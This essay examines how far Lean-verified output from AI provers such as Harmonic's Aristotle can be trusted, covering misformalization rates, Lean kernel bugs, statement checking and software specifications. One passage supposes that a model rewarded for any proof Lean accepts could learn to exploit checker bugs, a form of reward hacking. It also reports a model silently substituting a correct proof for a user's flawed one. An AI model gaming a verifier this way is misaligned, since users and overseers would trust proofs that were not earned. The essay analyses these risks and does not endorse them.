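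Simple arithmetic can explain such a result. Suppose that a share e of a system's compiling outputs is unfaithful, that the judge wrongly rejects a share f of the faithful ones, and that it wrongly accepts a share m of the unfaithful ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose AI judges wrongly reject 10% of faithful outputs and miss 10% of unfaithful ones. Then 79% of their rejections are correct if 30% of the outputs are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct if 1% are. Reviewers found about 11% of Aristotle's outputs unfaithful, and at that rate roughly half of the rejections would be correct. In the audit, the reviewers agreed with 4 of the AI judges' 7 rejections of compiling outputs.

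### A harder test

In *AIProver*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report by far the lowest score for Aristotle. They asked it to translate 771 theorems and their proofs completely from English into Lean. Of these theorems, 700 came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and an AI model had translated them into English. The other 71 came from a research-level logic textbook. The theorems are long, with a median of 283 words, and none had a public Lean version that a system could have memorized.

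Each system had four attempts. Aristotle produced code that compiled for 43.2% of the theorems, and a complete formalization with the right meaning for 18.4%. It did best in number theory, with 29%, and worst in logic and related fields, with 13.4%. The judges were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For the Mizar theorems, each compared Aristotle's statement with the Mizar original and, separately, with the English text. A single "no" among the four verdicts was enough to reject the statement, a strict rule that will reject some faithful ones.

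Other systems also often produced formalizations that compiled but did not match the original statements. With Claude Opus 5, the output of Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, compiled 92.2% of the time but was correct 41.9% of the time. AIProver, a rival system that Jana and colleagues are presenting, scored 36.7% on its own and 79.8% when Claude Code used it as a tool.

A difference in software versions may partly explain Aristotle's low compile rate. Jana and colleagues checked every system's output with Lean 4.23.0, but the file Aristotle wrote in January for *From 2.8% to 100%* was for Lean 4.24.0. Mathlib's definitions and their names change between versions, so code that compiles with one can fail with another.

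### What the rates have in common

| | Rivin | Zhang and colleagues | Jana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 823 problems in analysis | 59 textbook statements | 771 long theorems, mostly from Mizar |
| Aristotle's task | Statement and proof | Statement only | Statement and proof, from a written proof |
| Judge of meaning | Not named | Three people | Two AI models |
| Passed Lean | 97.6% | 89.8% | 43.2% |
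| Passed Lean and judged right | At most 67.3% | 79.7% | 18.4% |
| Judged right, among those that passed Lean | At most 69% | 89% | 43% |

These figures don't show whether Aristotle got better or worse over time, because the material, the task and the judge all changed between studies. Jana and colleagues also counted the best of four attempts, which raises their percentages. None of the three studies identifies the version of Aristotle it tested, and Harmonic has changed the system considerably since the olympiad. The scores can rank Aristotle against its competitors only within a single study, and in all three the researchers were comparing it with a system of their own.

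Even if Rivin's judge misjudged one in ten correct formalizations and one in ten incorrect ones, the true share of correct formalizations would be about 72% instead of 67%, so its errors would explain little of the gap. The human audit, which has the most reliable verdicts and the easiest material, also found misformalizations among the statements that Lean accepted. For someone who asks Aristotle a textbook question in English, the most relevant estimate so far is an error rate of around one in nine. The rate for research-level theorems is probably a good deal higher.

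## Does checked output make AI reasoning trustworthy?

Harmonic's founders want people to be able to trust AI reasoning in general. Tudor Achim's position is that the company solved this problem upfront, by requiring formally verified output. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution, described the goal as "a superintelligence we can trust even in the absence of mechanistic understanding", so that nobody would need to know how the model works inside. Written out in steps, the argument is:

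1. Lean accepts only valid proofs.
2. The formal statement says what the user meant.
3. So the user can rely on the answer without reading the proof or understanding the model.
4. The same holds for software and other quantitative reasoning.

A valid proof of the right statement settles a question, whoever or whatever found it. The harder issues are whether the statement is the right one and how much people infer from the proof beyond the theorem itself.

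### Bugs in the checker

In the summer of 2026, several people found ways to make Lean accept a false theorem. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a claim about sequences of whole numbers. The proof contained no `sorry` but relied on a bug in Lean's kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug on July 28, and Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later. In a postmortem, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, attributed the bug to the implementation, not to Lean's underlying logic. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the main passages.

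Lean's release notes (2026) add that the bug could defeat even comparator, the strict procedure described earlier. An up-to-date copy of nanoda, an independently written kernel, would have rejected the false proof, but a copy one week older accepted it because of an unrelated bug in nanoda.

Lean's developers released more fixes in August. Their notes for the August 21 release credit some of the discoveries to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. The nanoda kernel also accepted one false proof, although the developers believe that another kernel, lean4lean, did not have the bug. Lean4lean did share the July bug, but the current version of nanoda did not. This supports the case for running several kernels, which Lean's developers made in a June 2026 presentation, since a disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would reveal alone.

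In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a fault outside Lean's kernel. Lean can accept a proof step based on the result of compiled code, and for one operation the compiled code did not match the operation's definition in Lean's logic. `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom for the resulting false proof, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem. Lean's developers finished fixing the mismatch five days after the report.

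These false proofs needed contrived code that a human would hardly write by accident, but a model could in principle learn to exploit a kernel bug if its training rewards any proof that Lean accepts. A Harmonic employee wrote on Hacker News that the company does "a heck of a lot of RL on theorem proving". RL is reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding the model for successful proofs.

Nobody has reported Aristotle exploiting a fault in Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit Lean's remaining faults, but he sees no sign that one has. He also notes that several AI results without Lean proofs have needed retractions, but so far none with a Lean proof has. A proof can be treated as valid for nearly every purpose if it passes current versions of two or three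 kernels and someone has checked its axioms.

### How far a short statement helps

The best defence of the claim about meaning is that a statement is far shorter than its proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, in a proof that runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read all of it. But Mathlib's statement of the ordinary Riemann hypothesis takes about a line. The hypothesis is that every complex number s with ζ(s) = 0, other than 1 and the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. The generalized version replaces ζ with a family of similar functions. A number theorist can easily check a statement of that length.

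This works well because mathematicians have used Mathlib's zeta function for years and have proved many of its familiar properties. When the definitions are new, the theorem's length is a poor guide to how much someone has to check.

In the thread Nguyễn started about Erdős problem 124, Kevin Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which says that two numbers attached to an elliptic curve (a kind of cubic equation) are equal. One measures how many rational solutions the equation has, and the other is the number of times the curve's L-function vanishes at 1. In Lean the conjecture could be a single equation, but when Buzzard wrote in November 2025, Mathlib defined neither number.

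The second number is easy to define incorrectly. The L-function is usually introduced as an infinite series, which converges absolutely only at points with real part greater than 3/2. Its value at 1 comes from extending the function beyond that region. Mathlib assigns the value 0 to any sum of complex numbers that does not converge absolutely. If someone defined the L-function in Lean by the series alone, it would be 0 everywhere near 1, for every curve. The theorem would still state that the two numbers are equal, but the second would no longer depend on the curve, and a reader would have to check the definition to notice.

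The Harmonic employee on Hacker News acknowledged that Mathlib lacked many key definitions in topology, probability and linear algebra. Aristotle can sometimes write the missing definitions, but the employee thought that people should write a field's key definitions and central theorems so that they fit the rest of the library. This is good advice, and the definitions and theorems it covers are also the parts that most need checking.

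Even a short statement in familiar terms can fail to express the intended problem. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent that works in English instead of Lean, on 700 of Erdős's open problems. Of the 200 answers that people graded as definitely right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant. In most of the other 50, Aletheia had interpreted a technical term in a different but legitimate sense, often making the problem trivial.

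The flaw in Problem 75 was harder to spot. Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem, and the website had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős. But Erdős's own wording was flawed, and it took outside experts to notice. Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification cannot help with such difficulties.

A milder case is OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The announcement was that a smooth flow can "blow up", or stop being smooth, in finite time. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the result covers fluids pushed by a smooth outside force, which the official prize problem allows. A formal statement that includes the force is therefore faithful to the prize problem. It is still unknown whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force.

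### Ways of checking the statement

Expert reading is the most common check, and it exposed the problem with 124. The reader must know the field and be able to read Lean, and if the question comes from an old paper, may also need to know what its author was trying to ask. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) looked at a large collection of results that OpenAI released after the Navier–Stokes proof. They report, without giving a count, that many of the formal versions "diverge in subtle or significant ways" from the informal ones.

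A user who can't read Lean can ask an AI system to translate the formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original question. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, object that someone still has to establish that the translation back is faithful. In the earlier subtraction example, the Lean statement that a − b is at least 0 for natural numbers can translate back into exactly the sentence the user typed, without mentioning the convention that 2 − 5 = 0. A better translation would mention it, but the system would have to recognize that it matters.

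Other AI systems can also compare the formal statements with the originals. In spring 2026, Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations, and AI systems did most of the checking for meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users' reactions. One user, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book for which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalized, and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. These are individual readers' comments, not an audit of all 26 books, but any competent review should have caught errors on that scale.

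Independent formalizations are a stronger check. If two people translate the same question separately and Lean proves their versions equivalent, it is unlikely that only one of them made a mistake. But both translations can have the same flaw. Two careful translations of Erdős's 1997 wording of problem 124 would agree, but neither would express the harder question.

One way to check a definition is to prove test lemmas, which are facts that should hold if the definition is right. Mathlib includes a proof that ζ(2) = π²/6, which would be very unlikely to hold if its zeta function were wrong. An even simpler test, whether x + 1 satisfies the definition, would have exposed the earlier faulty definition of "all coefficients are odd". For the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, someone could compute the two numbers for a few well-understood curves. Lean can check all these tests, but somebody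 has to know the concept well enough to choose them. A wrong definition can also pass if the tests only cover cases where it agrees with the right one.

Each of these checks helps, but each depends at some point on a person or an AI system judging what the words mean. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system could do this reliably in all cases. Their example is a textbook that defines n as the least natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. For some families of equations, no program can always decide whether it does, even with an oracle for the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops.

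Lean may not report an error when n doesn't exist. For example, the equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no least n without a solution. Mathlib's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so the Lean version has n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

The argument is less convincing as evidence of a practical limit on AI translators. The theorem is about every possible text, and human translators face the same limit. A translator can also write "if such an n exists" as a hypothesis, which keeps the author's assumption visible without settling whether it is true.

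A shared library offers more protection than any check on a single result, because many people use its definitions and report problems with them. Avigad and colleagues want large-scale formalization to build on such libraries. Their proposals, which Alonso (2026) summarizes in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, include human management and public review of additions. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians, also recommends that subject experts guide the construction of formal libraries.

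### What a Lean proof says about the English one

Many users also have a proof in English, written by themselves or an AI system, and want to know whether a successful Lean proof means the English one is right too.

The Harmonic employee on Hacker News wrote that Aristotle has a good chance of translating a correct English proof into Lean, and that success is "a strong vote of confidence that your English proof is solid". Success is weaker evidence the more often Aristotle also produces valid Lean proofs from flawed proofs of true theorems, as it did from its own flawed draft for olympiad problem 4.

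If Aristotle finishes 90% of sound proofs and 10% of flawed ones, a user who initially gave a proof even odds of being sound should be 90% confident in it after Aristotle succeeds. If a stronger version could finish 70% of the flawed ones, by repairing them or finding another route, the user should be only 56% confident. So as Aristotle gets better at proving theorems, its success becomes weaker evidence that the original argument was sound.

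Bastounis and colleagues give an example with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked the model to turn this proof into Lean code that compiles, it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who checked only whether Lean accepted the result would have concluded that the original proof was correct.

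In another test, the English proof was correct. It showed that the trace of A² (the sum of its diagonal entries) is at least 0 for a real symmetric matrix A, by first changing to coordinates in which A is diagonal. The model's Lean proof instead wrote the trace directly as a sum of squares. This is arguably a nicer proof, but it does not check the change of coordinates that the user had relied on.

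The same thing happened in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, which has a long paper in English and a Lean formalization. Bastounis and colleagues compare two estimates in detail:

- One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, because it sums a different series, so it proves something weaker.
- A bound on the effect of pressure uses a single measure of the flow's size in the paper. The Lean version also involves the flow's gradient, and its proof avoids a published theorem on which the paper relies.

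The extra derivative may well be harmless, since the functions involved are smooth and so have derivatives of every order. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper still needs ordinary refereeing because Lean has not checked these estimates as the paper states them, but they do not claim that the paper is wrong. The formalization supports the final theorem, but a reader who wants to reuse the paper's bound with m + 4 derivatives has to verify it separately.

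Avigad and colleagues reach a similar position. Thanks to Lean, they have little doubt that OpenAI's solution is correct, even though they find the English proof mostly incomprehensible. That is a remarkable achievement for a yes-or-no question, but less satisfying for mathematicians who hoped the proof would explain something.

Some mathematicians already use Lean mainly as this kind of signal. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster published Lean-verified proofs of three results on related equations and held back a fourth result because its verification had not finished.

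Formalization can also test an English proof properly, if the people doing it follow the proof's argument. In *(auto)formalization, but why*, Lee (2026) cites the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to check that a proof was correct. Johan Commelin led the project with input from Scholze, and the contributors finished it in July 2022.

### Specifications for software

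For a program, the specification serves as the formal statement. Harmonic's score of 96.8% on VERINA, the benchmark of 189 programming tasks, should therefore be read with care, because it includes specifications that Aristotle disproved. Aristotle proved that the program met its specification in 84.7% of the tasks.

A specification that is too weak is more dangerous than a false one, because it can still be proved. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Real programs have far more properties that programmers take for granted, and there is no textbook definition to compare them with.

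Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, show how to avoid relying on AI for much of this. They verify cryptographic code written in Rust. Conventional tools convert the code to Lean, separate libraries supply the specifications, and Aristotle and another AI prover fill in the proofs. Klaus and colleagues write that "AI output cannot compromise soundness", because the kernel checks every proof. This is true of the proofs, but the security of the deployed code also depends on the conversion tools and specification libraries, so these deserve most of a reviewer's time.

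kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a version of a widely used compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Testing turned up two bugs, neither of them in the proved code. A comment on Hacker News quotes the explanation: one, which could let an attacker make the program unavailable, was "a missing specification", and the other was in the C++ runtime that Lean programs use when they run. The September fault that Trail of Bits found was of a related kind, since users run the compiled program while the theorem is about its definition in Lean's logic.

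Limited specifications can still be useful. One commenter in the earlier Hacker News thread said that "build me a todo list app" is far too vague to formalize, but that one could still prove that everything the app does finishes in a reasonable time. Such a proof rules out only one way for the app to fail.

The argument is weaker outside mathematics and software. Achim told The Cognitive Revolution that "mathematics is reasoning", and gave physics problems and tax returns as examples. Labenz objected that almost no other field can be verified in the same way. Achim answered that abstract mathematics keeps turning out to be useful, as number theory did for secure digital commerce. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. For a tax return, Lean could confirm that the amount due follows from the stated income and a formal version of the tax rules. An accountant would still have to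 judge whether those rules match the law, and no proof could show that the taxpayer had reported all of their income.
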